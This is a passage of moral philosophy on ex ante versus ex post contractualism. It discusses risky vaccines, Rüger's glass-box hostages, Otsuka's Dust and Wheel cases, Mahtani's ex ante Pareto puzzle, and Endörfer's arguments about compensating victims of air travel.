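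Otsuka devised the original version of this case. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, describes it as an apparent problem for egalitarians, because they seem unable to explain why one outcome is better, while prioritarians can easily do so. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's solution is to have f rise more and more slowly. This lets them count an improvement in Ann's prospects from 40 to 60 for more than an improvement in Bob's from 60 to 80, without comparing her to a boy who never exists.

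Hyams (2015), in *Hypothetical choice, egalitarianism, and the separateness of persons*, offers a different reason to separate compensation from justification. He argues that when someone is worse off because of a risk they did not choose, this is worse if they would have declined the risk. Two people might face the same odds and suffer the same loss, though only one of them would have agreed to the gamble. If the chance of benefiting were itself compensation, both would have received the same compensation. Hyams's view makes more sense if what matters is whether we can justify the risk to each of them.

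Ex ante contractualists therefore cannot compare the dead child to a patient at the dentist, who does get the benefit. But they may not need the comparison, since Scanlon's test is whether we can justify an act to each person, and the greater burden principle often requires people to accept losses without compensation. In those cases, though, we can tell them that someone else would have suffered more. We cannot say this to the parents of a child who died under the risky vaccine, because the safe one would have left no child worse off than on crutches, so we can only tell them that the risky vaccine was a good bet for her.

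A person's expected welfare depends on how we pick her out. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Anna Mahtani describes a doctor who has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. A receptionist tells the doctor that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late. The doctor thinks Alice and Belinda are equally likely to be Ms Smith. A full dose would give a patient a welfare of 10, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. If the doctor gives the full dose to whoever arrived first, Alice and Belinda each have an expected welfare of 5, which is better than the 4 they would get from sharing it. But if we describe the same two women as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, Ms Smith is certain to get 10 and Ms Jones is certain to get 0.

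So whether the loser's possible loss comes with a possible gain of her own depends on whether the doctor thinks of her by her first name or as Ms Jones. Mahtani objects to simply treating first names as the right way to identify the patients, because choosing one way of identifying people over another is itself a moral choice, and the ex ante Pareto principle was supposed to rest only on concern for each person's prospects. She suggests that we count a policy as better for everyone only if it comes out better however we identify them, and notes that the same problem affects measures that combine prospects with outcomes. On her stricter version of the principle, the risky medicine for Adam and Bill no longer counts as better for everyone. It still gives each boy better prospects when we identify him by name, but if there is already a fact about which of them will do badly, it lowers the expected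 utility of the child identified in that way from 0.8 to 0.65.

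## Does it matter that nobody knows who the victims will be?

Like the doctor who does not know whether Alice or Belinda is Ms Jones, a government may know that a policy will harm particular people without knowing which people. Rüger constructs such a case from Frick's Vaccine 3, which is certain to fail 1,000 identified children because they carry a certain gene. In Rüger's version, Vaccine 3*, doctors have tested all one million children and found the gene in exactly 1,000. But their computer system breaks down before they can tell anyone, and they can no longer match the results to the children.

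Each child's expected welfare is then 9.99, compared with 8 for the safe Vaccine 1. An ex ante contractualist must therefore forbid Vaccine 3 and permit Vaccine 3*, although the two cases differ only in the computer failure, and the same number of children die of the same disease because of the same gene.

To show that not knowing who the victims will be should make no difference, Rüger adds Vaccine 3**, which is also certain to fail 1,000 unknown children, very probably a different 1,000. Neither vaccine is better, so the government picks Vaccine 3* at random. Then a technician restores the records, and the government learns which children Vaccine 3* will fail. On the ex ante view, each of them now has a complaint of 9.99 against it, while nobody has a complaint of more than 0.01 against Vaccine 3**, so the government must switch. But switching only moves the deaths to 1,000 other children,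 whose genes make their deaths just as certain. Rüger calls this an unnecessary second lottery, and it is hard to see how the government could justify it to the second group.

Frick discusses a similar case in which a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. He thinks the government may vaccinate without the test, because there are justifiable limits on what it must spend to learn more about each child, and on the evidence it has, the vaccine is very likely to help her. If this is right when a test is expensive, it must also be right when nobody can recover the results. But although limits on spending are a good reason not to identify the victims, they are a weaker reason to treat all one million children as if each had excellent odds when the government knows that 1,000 of them have no chance.

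### Twenty-six hostages

The vaccine cases compare deaths with a serious disability. In Rüger's Glass Box Villain, the lesser harm is much smaller. A villain has locked 26 hostages, from Ann to Zeta, in separate glass boxes. Twenty-five boxes have extra-heavy glass and one has ordinary glass. A bystander must choose between one shot at the box with ordinary glass, which will kill the person inside, and a shot at each of the other 25. The heavy glass will deflect those bullets but will crack, permanently disfiguring the people behind it. If the bystander refuses to choose, all 26 die.

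Rüger puts a healthy life at 10, a life with the disfigurement at 9.5 and death at 0. When everyone can see Zeta in the last box, she has a complaint of 10 and each of the others has a complaint of 0.5. The others may not combine their complaints, so both ex ante and ex post contractualists save Zeta. In another version, the boxes are opaque, and neither the bystander nor the hostages know who is in the last one.

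| Choice | Welfare of a hostage in the last box (1 chance in 26) | Welfare of a hostage in another box (25 chances in 26) | Expected welfare of each hostage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shot at the last box | 0 | 10 | 9.62 |
| Shots at the other 25 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.52 |

When the glass is opaque, the ex ante view requires the bystander to have the person in the last box killed. The ex post view gives the same verdict whether or not the glass is opaque.

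The new verdict also depends on how many hostages there are. The bystander gives each hostage a better expected outcome by choosing the disfigurements when the heavy boxes hold fewer than 20 hostages, and by choosing the death when they hold more than 20. Twenty is also the number at which losses of 0.5 add up to one loss of 10, so the ex ante verdict changes at the same point as a utilitarian's. Rüger objects that this is the kind of aggregation contractualists wanted to avoid.

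Frick can accept the verdict. He calls this sort of reasoning "counting the numbers without aggregating", because extra hostages matter only by lowering each hostage's own chance of being in the last box. No hostage has to give anything up for the others' sake, and all 26 would ask for the single shot. Rüger concedes that his objection partly assumes what he wants to show, since he expects contractualists to find the verdict dubious from the start. He is right to insist that the number of hostages makes no difference to how badly the shot harms the person it kills, but ex ante contractualists don't deny this.

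A second reply would be that the person in the last box never had a 25 in 26 chance of escaping. The villain has already put someone there, so the single shot isn't in everyone's interest. Jeff McMahan and Tom Sinclair suggested this reply to Rüger, who thinks it is correct but that Frick cannot use it. Which children have the gene is also already settled, so if such facts count, Vaccine 3* is as bad as Vaccine 3. But Frick counts only the available evidence, and thinks it makes no moral difference whether anything beyond that evidence is undecided.

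Frick also defends rescuing Gareth, the trapped miner, with an argument for giving priority to identified people. Rüger points out that this argument works only because Gareth has a stronger claim than any other miner. In the opaque boxes all the claims are equal, so the argument gives no reason to treat Zeta better when we can see her. An ex ante contractualist could reply that he never needed such a reason, because Zeta's complaint is 10 when we can see her, and nobody has a complaint that large when we can't. But this brings us back to whether complaints should depend on what we can see. When many miners' lives are at stake, Frick appeals to people's general well-being, but that doesn't help him here, because the single shot also produces the higher total, 250 against 247.5.

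### Dust and Wheel

Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but gives up Frick's assumption about probability. He begins with a series of cases devised by Otsuka, in which a comet carrying a pathogen will kill millions of people in the American Midwest unless the government stops it. There are two ways to do so. The first releases a hazard over Florida, and Bob Johnson, who can't get away in time, will lose a leg. In the case called Dust, the second sends a cloud of dust over California, where forty million people live. The dust will kill exactly one of them, who has a genetic predisposition to react to it, but nobody knows who that is.

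On the scale used for the vaccines, Bob has a complaint of about 2. If we divide the loss of a life by forty million, each Californian has a complaint of 0.00000025, so an ex ante contractualist of Frick's kind would send the dust to California and let someone die to save Bob's leg. Otsuka and Steuwer both think this is wrong. They also agree that adding up the Californians' complaints would be a poor way to avoid this result, because the football viewers' combined complaints would then outweigh Jones's in the transmitter room case. Otsuka distinguishes the two cases on the ground that one Californian will die, whereas no viewer suffers the viewers' combined annoyance.

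Steuwer argues that an ex ante contractualist can say this too. Before the government decides, one particular person is already "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", and it will be the same person whatever the government decides. If it chooses the dust, that person's risk of death is 100 per cent, and we would put it at 1 in 40 million only because we don't know who the person is.

Philosophers call these objective chance and epistemic probability, or credence. Before someone tosses a fair coin, heads has an objective chance of one half, because nothing has yet settled how it will land. After it has landed under her hand, she should still be only 50 per cent confident that it is heads, but now the reason is that she doesn't know how it landed. When we know an objective chance, our confidence should normally match it, which is why the two are easy to confuse.

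In Otsuka's next case, Wheel, the second option replaces the gene with a gigantic roulette wheel in the sky above everyone in California. The wheel spins at random and drops a ball that kills exactly one person. Otsuka would still choose Florida, but Steuwer would not, because before the wheel spins, nobody in California is bound to die. "The Californian whom the ball will hit" could turn out to be any of forty million people, and each of them really does have a 1 in 40 million chance of death.

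Steuwer calls his position objective ex ante contractualism. Like Frick, he assesses complaints before the act, but he measures them by the objective chances people face. The three views give these verdicts on the cases so far.

| Case | What settles who dies | Ex ante view, by the evidence | Objective ex ante view | Ex post view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine 1 or Vaccine 3* | Genes, before the decision | Vaccine 3* | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 1 |
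| Opaque glass boxes | The villain, before the decision | Kill one | Disfigure 25 | Disfigure 25 |
| Dust | A gene, before the decision | California | Florida | Florida |
| Wheel | Chance, after the decision | California | California | Florida |

Steuwer's view therefore avoids both of Rüger's examples, and it matches the difference between luckless and doomed victims better than Frick's own theory does. It also covers a version of the pilots' story that Frick's Decomposition Test misses. Suppose the air base draws lots for the one-way missions, but nobody learns the result. Every pilot boards a plane, and those in the empty ones find out only at the first target, after which they may fly to another base. On the evidence at take-off, each pilot has a 50 per cent chance of survival instead of the usual 25, so Frick's test seems to allow the order. Steuwer finds this plan just as objectionable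 as the original, because half the men are in planes that can't return. Others may feel less sure, since every pilot has reason to prefer it to the original and fewer men would die.

### Speaking to one person

Steuwer explains why genes and roulette wheels should differ morally by imagining the US president apologising to whoever will die. She could address Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara by name, "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", whoever that is, or "the Californian who is going to die", whoever that turns out to be. In each speech she says that other people's complaints outweighed this person's, and that she believes the policy is justifiable to this person too.

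Steuwer thinks the first two speeches are equally good. Each is for one person, and Charlotte's name and date of birth are irrelevant to how the policy affects her. Frick might object that the president can't justify anything to a person she can't find. But contractualists ask whether an act is justifiable, not whether anyone has delivered the justification, and they already take account of complaints that nobody makes. Since they already idealise this much, they have little reason to make justifiability depend on the limits of our knowledge.

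The third speech is different if chance has not yet determined the victim. The president is then not addressing any one person, because her words refer to one Californian if the ball falls in one place and to another if it falls elsewhere. Steuwer argues that contractualists owe justification to separate people, and that the addressee of this speech is a compound of many possible victims.

Bob Johnson can make the same point. If the government chooses Florida in Wheel, he can ask whose complaint was strong enough to justify the loss of his leg. Nobody can tell him, because the wheel will never spin. Steuwer adds that any single Californian would have been obliged to accept a 1 in 40 million risk of death to save Bob's leg, for instance by calling an ambulance that might skid and kill her. If she could not have refused that risk for her own sake, she can hardly complain that the government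 did not refuse it on her behalf.

This argument is strong against anyone who thinks a victim must exist as a definite person before the act, but it is less clear that contractualists should think so. Suppose a company buries waste that will certainly poison one child a century from now. Who that child will be depends on many meetings and births that haven't happened, so the company has no particular person to speak to today. Most people would still think the child has more than a tiny fraction of a complaint against the company. An ex post contractualist can say that the third speech is a good apology even though it comes before the harm.

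### Genes, coins and the moment of decision

Steuwer's view would be useless if the laws of physics determined every event. The roulette ball's path would have been fixed long before anyone built the wheel, and Wheel would differ from Dust only in having a more complicated cause. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at that level and thinks contractualists should not rest a moral theory on them.

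In reply, Steuwer argues that a process can be determined when we describe particles and still be chancy when we describe people and coins. We couldn't work out how the next toss will land from a complete history of people, coins and their visible movements. No one can choose to toss a coin with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. We can only choose whether to toss it, so he thinks the chances that matter are those that go with that choice. He also points out that sciences such as evolutionary theory use probabilities to explain events, and that our ignorance can't explain why an ice cube melts.

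On this account, the objective view permits most of the activities that cause gridlock for ex post contractualists. The past, described at the level of people and vehicles, does not determine who will die on the roads next year, and the same is true of accidents on building sites. By contrast, if a lottery kills whoever has the earliest birthday in the year, the victim is already determined, even if nobody knows anyone's birthday.

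Medicines are a harder case because a vaccine might kill through a random mutation or through an inherited predisposition, and Steuwer accepts that the mechanism can decide whether a government may use it. He thinks it is rational to take a vaccine against a non-fatal disease despite a small risk of a lethal allergic reaction, and that governments may impose such gambles on a large scale. But he also says that a death from an allergic reaction is not random in the way a road death is. If the people who will react already have the allergy, each has an undiscounted complaint, and his theory seems to forbid the vaccine. Likewise, the compound that cures a town's aching joints would be permissible if it killed residents at random, but not if it killed those with an undetected weakness. Many people would find it odd for the council's duty to depend on this when nobody can test for the weakness.

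It is also unclear why a gene belongs to the same level of description as people and coins, while the position of a molecule doesn't. One answer is that we could in principle test for a gene. But then the view depends on what someone could find out, which leads back towards Frick's question of how much a government must spend on finding out.

Timing raises a further problem. Zameska describes a revolver with one round in its six chambers, pointed at a person after someone has spun the cylinder. The risk was objective before the spin and is a matter of ignorance after it, so the label depends on which moment we pick. Steuwer can say that we should pick the moment of the act. But suppose the roulette wheel in California spins behind a screen at noon, and the ball stays where it lands until the government decides. Steuwer's answer then implies that the government may choose California a minute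 before noon but must choose Florida a minute after, although it has learned nothing and the number of deaths will be the same. This is close to Rüger's objection to Frick about the technician who restores the records, except that here nobody has to read anything.

Zameska proposes asking whether we know that somebody occupies the victim's position. Somebody is certainly in front of the revolver. Given a choice between pulling the revolver's trigger and destroying an opaque box that has a 1 in 6 chance of containing someone, Zameska would destroy the box, because there may be nobody there to whom we owe a justification. The answer is the same if a truly random device fires the gun, so this test differs from the distinction between luckless and doomed victims. Somebody is certain to occupy the victim's position in both Dust and Wheel, so they are alike by this test. But Zameska offers it only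 as a refinement of the ex post view, and an ex ante contractualist will ask why certainty that there is a victim should matter more than each person's odds.

### Ten deaths and one leg

A different objection to Steuwer is that he undervalues statistical victims. If the wheel drops ten balls instead of one, each Californian's risk is still only 1 in 4 million, so on the objective view ten deaths are still preferable to the loss of Bob's leg.

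Steuwer's view doesn't always favour the person we can name. In an example he simplifies from Caspar Hare, a rescuer can go north and save one person for certain, or go south and toss a coin that decides which of two others she saves. Steuwer lets people combine their complaints when each is close in strength to the opposing complaint. The two people in the south can each complain of losing a 50 per cent chance of survival and of an unfair division of chances, and their combined complaints outweigh the northerner's. So the rescuer should go south, although nobody yet knows whom she will save.

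For the ten balls, Steuwer relies on a comparison with a vaccine that would spare all Californians a two-month limp but kill about ten of them. He thinks the government is permitted to use it. It also seems that we should save Bob's leg rather than spare any number of people a temporary limp. If we then say that ten unknown lives matter more than Bob's leg, our priorities form a circle: preventing the limps comes before saving the ten, saving the ten comes before saving the leg, and saving the leg comes before preventing the limps. Steuwer breaks the circle by arguing that the government is choosing between Bob's leg and a very small reduction in forty million people's risks, not between Bob's leg and ten lives.

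An ex post contractualist would break the circle elsewhere, by refusing the vaccine. The circle shows that we must abandon at least one of the judgments, but not which one. Steuwer accepts that enough deaths would override Bob's complaint, just as most people who believe in rights think that a great enough catastrophe can override a right.

### Names and diseases

Both Frick and Steuwer rely on facts about each person's prospects, but they describe people differently. Steuwer illustrates the choice between descriptions with two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease x and the other has disease y, but the doctor doesn't know which has which, and she must give both the same treatment. One treatment would leave the patient with x at a welfare level of 10 and the patient with y at 5, while another would leave both at 7. If she thinks of the patients as Deborah and Eric, the first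 treatment is better for both, because it gives each an expected welfare of 7.5. If she thinks of them as "the patient with disease x" and "the patient with disease y", the first treatment is better for the patient with x and worse for the patient with y.

Steuwer thinks the doctor should identify her patients by their diseases rather than their names, because she knows that their interests conflict and the names conceal this. Ossenkopp also sees a hidden conflict in such cases. In one of his examples, everyone in a town will lose a finger unless they are vaccinated, but the vaccine will kill exactly ten unknown residents who have gene X. He proposes an ex ante view that takes account of how one person's outcome depends on another's. This view seems to classify some cases differently from Steuwer's, because the outcomes in Wheel are also linked. If the ball misses one Californian, it must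 hit another, even though nothing has yet settled which one.

Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, first argued that such choices of description leave the ex ante Pareto principle incomplete. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, she shows that the problem arises in almost every case with at least two people and some uncertainty. Suppose a coin has rolled under the sofa. We can define "the F" as Chris if it landed heads and Dom if it landed tails, and "the F*" as the other person. These phrases refer to the same two people as the names "Chris" and "Dom", but the prospects that go with the phrases may be quite different from those that go with the names.

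Mahtani doubts that we can exclude the phrases just because they look artificial. Someone who has seen the coin might show us photographs of the F and tell us about his life, until we knew him far better than we knew "Chris". Allowing only proper names does not help either, because we can name the F "Frank".

She considers two ways of completing the principle. On the lax reading, which she calls subvaluationist, one policy is better for everyone if it is better under at least one way of describing the people. This reading makes the principle almost equivalent to utilitarianism. Suppose six people would get 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and someone has rolled a die out of sight. We can use the unknown result to define six new descriptions, each equally likely to refer to any of the six people. Every description then has an expected welfare of 2, one sixth of the total. We can do the same with any policy,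 so whichever has the higher total will be better for "everyone". A policy that takes 9 from one known person and gives 0.02 to each of 999 others would count as better for "everyone", although that person has no chance of gaining anything.

Mahtani prefers the strict reading, which she calls supervaluationist. It requires a policy to come out better under every description, so the treatment for Deborah and Eric fails because it is worse for the patient with disease y. The strict reading still gives clear results when everyone has the same welfare in each possible outcome. Suppose a gamble will leave Harry and Ian both at 9 or both at 0, with equal chances. Each has an expected welfare of 4.5 however we describe them, so the gamble is better for both than a sure 4.

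Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that this is too strict. A doctor has one dose of medicine for Alice and Belinda, and splitting it would do each of them almost no good. Tossing a coin for the whole dose gives both much better prospects. But if we call whoever wins "Ms Lucky" and whoever loses "Ms Unlucky", Ms Unlucky gets nothing from the toss and a tiny benefit from the split, so the toss is no longer better for everyone. Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, agrees that her principle applies in fewer cases than we might expect, but replies that we can't go back to the old version because it is incoherent. She adds that her principle no longer recommends the toss but doesn't forbid it, and the doctor may have other reasons to prefer a fair lottery to a nearly useless split.

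For contractualists, the problem extends beyond the coin-toss case. If we allow descriptions like Ms Unlucky, we must also allow "the child who does worst" under Vaccine 2, the vaccine with a separate 1 in 1,000 risk for each child. That child's expected welfare is 9.99 if only one child is vaccinated, but it drops as more children are added, and once there are 224 it falls below the 8 that the safe vaccine guarantees. The strict principle therefore no longer supports Vaccine 2 for a million children, which is Frick's main example.

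A defender of Steuwer could allow only descriptions that already refer to a particular person when we act. This would allow "the patient with disease y" but exclude "the child who does worst" if the failures are truly random. This is the kind of moral choice between descriptions that Mahtani hoped to avoid, but Steuwer has at least argued for it. With this restriction, Vaccine 2 would again be better for everyone, and so would tossing a coin for the medicine, if the doctor decides before the coin has landed.

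## What can those who are harmed claim after a policy all had reason to accept?

If a doctor tosses a coin to decide whether Alice or Belinda gets her only dose of medicine, the loser may agree that the doctor was right to toss the coin and still ask for something afterwards, such as painkillers or the next dose to arrive. An ex ante contractualist can justify the toss to her by pointing to her prospects at the time. It is less clear that those prospects also determine how other people may treat her once she has lost.

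### Rules that everyone accepts in advance

Scanlon's lottery for forced medical experiments raises what Suikkanen calls the Problem of Ex Ante Rules. Suppose a country of ten million people picks 100 subjects by lottery. Each subject loses 8 on the scale used for the vaccines, and the medical knowledge is worth 0.01 to everybody else. Before the draw, each citizen has an expected loss of 0.00008 and an expected gain of about 0.01, so the lottery is a very good bet. After the draw, each of the 100 subjects has a complaint of 8 against the experiments, and nobody else has a complaint above 0.01 against cancelling them.

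Frick uses his Decomposition Test to rule out the lottery, judging each act at the time someone performs it. According to Suikkanen, Frick thinks all contractualists should accept this test, including those who take the ex post view.

| Act | Strongest complaint against the act | Strongest complaint against not doing it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw the subjects | 0.00008 | about 0.01 | Passes |
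| Experiment on a person the draw has picked | 8 | 0.01 | Fails |
| Inject a child with the risky vaccine | 0.008 | about 2 | Passes |

A mass vaccination also takes many separate acts, in this case a million injections. By the time a nurse reaches the last child, some of the others may have died, but this child's odds are still 999 in 1,000. The result of the test would change if doctors learned halfway through that the vaccine never works for children with a certain blood group. Each remaining child in that group would then have a complaint of 8, and the nurses would have to stop injecting them. So besides blocking the lottery, the test can be used to determine when the authorities must revise a policy that they were right to start.

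Rüger uses "decompose" in another sense, to mean splitting a mass vaccination into one gamble for each child. The lottery for experiments can also be split into ten million good gambles. It fails only when we look at the acts one after another.

The test depends on somebody having to act after the draw. Suppose the authorities build a machine that picks the subjects, seizes them and performs the experiments, and that nobody can stop it once it is running. The only voluntary act is switching it on, when everybody's prospects are still good. The machine therefore passes the test, although most people would think it at least as bad as the doctor.

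An ex ante contractualist can still object to the machine on other grounds. Suikkanen reports that Scanlon's reasons for rejecting a principle include having no control over one's own body. Everyone in a country with such a machine gives up some of that control from the first day, including the people it never picks, so nobody needs to discount this complaint by the odds of selection. Endörfer gives a supporting example of a rule that lets people load five rounds into a six-chambered gun, aim it at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger once, provided they pay for any damage. He thinks contractualists on both sides would reject this rule whatever the size of the risk, because of what it means to permit such conduct. The same objection does not apply to the risky vaccine, because the nurse injects each child for that child's own sake.

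If that explanation is right, the lottery is wrong mainly because it uses people by force, and the timing of the doctor's act matters less than Frick thinks.

### Risks taken again and again

Repeated risks cause trouble for the ex ante view when each round benefits a different person at a small risk to all the others. Repetition alone does not. If a gamble is good for everyone once, and the gains add up, then a hundred such gambles are also good for everyone.

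In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, everyone has an ache that is a burden of 0.1. The doctor can cure only one patient at a time, and each treatment releases a vapour that gives each of the other 999 residents an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying some years later. A patient has a complaint of 0.1 against going untreated, while each neighbour has a complaint of only about 0.01 against the vapour. Nobody may add the neighbours' complaints together, so on the ex ante view the doctor should treat the patient.

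The same reasoning applies to every later patient. Once the doctor has treated the whole town, nobody has the ache, but each resident has about a 63 per cent chance of dying from the vapour. Every treatment passed Frick's test, but together they reduce each resident's expected welfare from 9.9 to about 3.7. An ex post contractualist would have stopped the doctor at the first patient, because even one release will probably kill somebody.

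Joe Horton has used cases with risk and several decisions to argue against partial aggregation, a related family of views on which many people's lesser claims can outweigh one person's greater claim only if they are close enough to it in strength. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, defends a view with limits of this sort. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that Horton's challenge isn't specific to risk, since the same arguments work when every outcome is certain. Wu thinks partial aggregation instead conflicts with certain principles about choices made over time, and that we should give up those principles. He argues that they clash with common intuitions, including that people are sometimes free to choose either of two options.

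Wu's first point also holds for the town. Suppose the vapour kills nobody but each neighbour is certain to lose 0.01, perhaps through a slight permanent cough. Each patient still has the stronger complaint, so the doctor still treats them all, and every resident ends up gaining 0.1 and losing 9.99. Since nothing here is uncertain, ex post contractualists have the same problem. It arises for anyone who compares complaints one at a time and judges each act separately.

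Contractualists have a natural answer, because Scanlon's test applies to general principles. Every resident can reject a rule of always treating the patient, because a rule of never treating anyone leaves them all far better off. But the doctor then has to turn away a particular patient who has the strongest complaint at that moment. He could tell the last patient in the queue that she has escaped 999 doses of vapour because he refused to treat her neighbours, and that it is now her turn to put up with the ache.

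The doctor's answer to her is good, but the authorities could say something very similar to a man they have picked for experiments, since he has benefited from medical knowledge gained through the suffering of earlier subjects. To accept the doctor's answer and reject theirs, an ex ante contractualist must say either that we can hold people to a generally beneficial rule when it leaves them with an ache but not when it subjects them to torture, or that forcing someone to suffer is worse than declining to treat them. Both replies are plausible, but they rely on something other than when somebody acts.

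Frick adds principles from outside contractualism to deal with large numbers of deaths. The philosopher Kerah Gordon-Solmon takes the opposite approach, according to a Queen's University notice about one of her articles. She too thinks contractualism does less well when a conflict involves substantial risks and benefits, but she looks for the solution in contractualism's own core ideas.

### What to tell the losers

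The Decomposition Test restricts what people may do to the losers, but it does not identify a reason for the losers to accept their loss. In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2022) argues that we ought to give them one, and that equal chances beforehand are not enough. It must also be true that the loser could easily have won. Ordinary lotteries meet this condition, but many lotteries in which the chances merely reflect somebody's ignorance do not.

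If the risky vaccine fails at random, the government can truthfully tell a dead child's parents that it could easily have worked for her. The government could not say this if her genes meant the vaccine was always going to fail her, even if nobody had known. Spiekermann's condition therefore divides these cases in much the same way as Steuwer's objective ex ante view, but on the basis of what we can say to people afterwards.

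Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, gives another reason why losers may have to accept a decision. He argues that in some cases everyone's claims agree when the agent has to act, because people who might later have conflicting claims have a duty to waive them for the sake of others. He would judge such cases by people's prospects, but thinks it a mistake to treat risk the same way in every case.

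Even if a loser has such a duty, it is not obvious how much she must give up. She might have to waive her objection to the policy but still keep a claim to help if it harms her. A father can agree that the government was right to vaccinate his daughter and still think it should pay for her care if the vaccine blinds her.

### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain this second claim. His main example is Jeb, Kumar's Amish farmer, who loses an arm to falling debris that he could neither foresee nor dodge. Jeb is one of the ten million people under the flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury.

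Kumar's defence of air travel, which requires airlines to take due care and to compensate anyone they injure, is a little puzzling on the ex ante view, because Jeb's risk is so small that his complaint would be weaker than a passenger's even without any prospect of compensation. *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (Cai 2022) argues that people can reject a risky practice if a similar benefit is available at a lower risk, which explains both requirements. Safety inspections improve Jeb's prospects by making an accident less likely, and compensation does so by making an accident less bad for him. If the airlines can offer both and still fly, he can reject a rule that leaves either out.

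Neither Kumar nor Cai has to say that the airline wronged Jeb. Endörfer uses "compensation" for whatever we owe people harmed by a risky practice, whether or not anyone acted wrongly. Cai holds that everybody who benefits from a risk should share the cost of compensating its victims. She also objects that most theories of social insurance take risks as given, when many risks are by-products of the institutions a society has chosen.

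Endörfer's objection is about the form of the compensation. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb for the loss of his arm, in Robert Nozick's sense of leaving the victim no worse off than if the accident had never happened. The airlines could promise this sum to anyone they injure. Or they could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance, which is $500,000 times one in a million, and owe the injured nothing more.

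| Scheme | Payment to Jeb | Payment to a neighbour who escapes injury | Expected payment to each person | Expected total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay the injured | $500,000 | $0 | $0.50 | $5 million |
| Pay everyone in advance | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $5 million |
| Do both | $500,000.50 | $0.50 | $1 | $10 million |
| Pay everyone double in advance | $1 | $1 | $1 | $10 million |

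If we judge the schemes by expected payments, the first two are equally good for everyone at risk, so nobody can reject either in favour of the other. If the airlines raise the advance payment from 50 cents to a dollar, the advance payment scheme becomes the better one. Someone would then have to tell Jeb, as he lies in his field without an arm, that the dollar he already received was his compensation. Endörfer thinks this would be callous, and that any theory on which it is justifiable to Jeb is mistaken.

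### Writing insurance into the policy

Endörfer considers several replies on behalf of the ex ante view. One is Cai's point that a guarantee of compensation spares people the fear of an uncompensated injury. Endörfer answers that few people worry much about a one-in-a-million risk, and that the airlines could pay a little extra in advance to those who do.

People are also often averse to risk, and might prefer the promise of $500,000 to a small sum in cash. Endörfer replies that they would accept the cash if the sum were large enough, and suggests $10,000. That would cost $100 billion for ten million people, so the passengers who pay for it might well object. But contractualists cannot add up the passengers' objections, and he expects each passenger's share to be small if enough of them contribute. He adds that paying the injured is cheaper only in expectation, since more people may be hurt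 than predicted, and that it may not be cheaper in every case.

The most obvious solution is to both give everyone a small payment for the risk and insure them against the injury from the start. Endörfer uses the last row of the table to respond that people who care only about the expected payment would be just as happy with twice the cash and no insurance.

This response is weaker than it looks, because ex ante contractualists compare people's expected welfare, and the table shows only their expected money. Suppose a dollar does ten times as much good for a farmer who has just lost an arm as for a healthy one. The promise of $500,000 is then worth as much to each farmer beforehand as $5 in cash, but it costs the airlines only 50 cents per farmer. If 100 million passengers share the cost, each pays 5 cents for the promise or 50 cents for the equivalent cash payment. Whatever sum the passengers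 are prepared to spend, at least the first 50 cents per farmer does more good as insurance. If the savings are suitably divided, insurance gives every farmer and every passenger better prospects than cash alone. Endörfer's opponents already accept the ex ante Pareto principle, which then requires them to insure Jeb.

The difference to each passenger is tiny, but that doesn't matter here because nobody has a complaint on the other side. Nor does it matter that insurance is cheaper only in expectation, since the ex ante view is about expectations. Endörfer's best remaining point is that insurance will not always be the better buy. A scheme may be expensive to run, or the people at risk may be so poor that they need a few dollars now more than protection from a remote accident. An ex ante contractualist would then have to give them cash, and if the debris hit one of them, the contractualist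 could not explain from the terms of the original bargain why anybody owed him more.

### Help after the accident

A defender of the ex ante view could say instead that we have a general duty to help people in serious need when it costs us little, whatever they agreed to earlier. Scanlon defends a principle of this kind. Endörfer thinks it leads to a dilemma. If the duty requires only emergency help, such as stopping the bleeding and driving Jeb to hospital, then it is still callous to leave him without a good artificial arm or his lost income. If it requires help worth as much as $500,000, ex post contractualists can use the same duty to permit air travel, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, that it forbids less.

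On the second half of this dilemma, ex ante contractualists can help Jeb fully, so it gives no reason to think they treat him callously. But their ex post opponents can help him fully too, so ex ante contractualists lose their advantage where money or care can put an injury right. They keep it where people die, since their opponents still have to prohibit flights that kill people.

Frick's test gives them a further reason to choose the generous duty. If Jeb asks for help and the passengers refuse, their refusal is a new decision that they must justify to him when they make it. By then he is certain to be without an arm. Split among 100 million passengers, $500,000 comes to half a cent each. No passenger's complaint about paying that could compare with Jeb's complaint about going without help, and the dollar he received last year makes almost no difference to either complaint.

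But this argument would justify the same help for a farmer who lost his arm to lightning. Many people think Jeb has a special claim on the passengers because their flights injured him. Cai's principle explains this claim, which a general duty to help the needy does not, because under it those who benefit from the risk bear the cost. A contractualist who adopts both principles can say that everyone owes Jeb an ambulance and that the passengers owe him the rest.

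Policies that improve everyone's prospects raise the same issue in a milder form, because the victim also had a chance of gaining. Suppose the compound that cures a town's aching joints blinds about ten of its 100,000 residents instead of killing them. Paying each of the ten $500,000 would cost the others about $50 each. If residents would still have accepted the compound at that price, and money does more good to someone who has gone blind, each of them would have wanted this insurance beforehand. The good odds that justified the compound are therefore no reason to refuse to compensate the ten.

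### When compensation lets the planes fly

Compensation matters even more to ex post contractualists, because it can change their verdict on the policy itself. On their view, an uncompensated victim's complaint rules out air travel. According to Endörfer, once the airlines guarantee enough compensation, the passengers who would lose the benefits of flying have the strongest complaint, so air travel is permissible.

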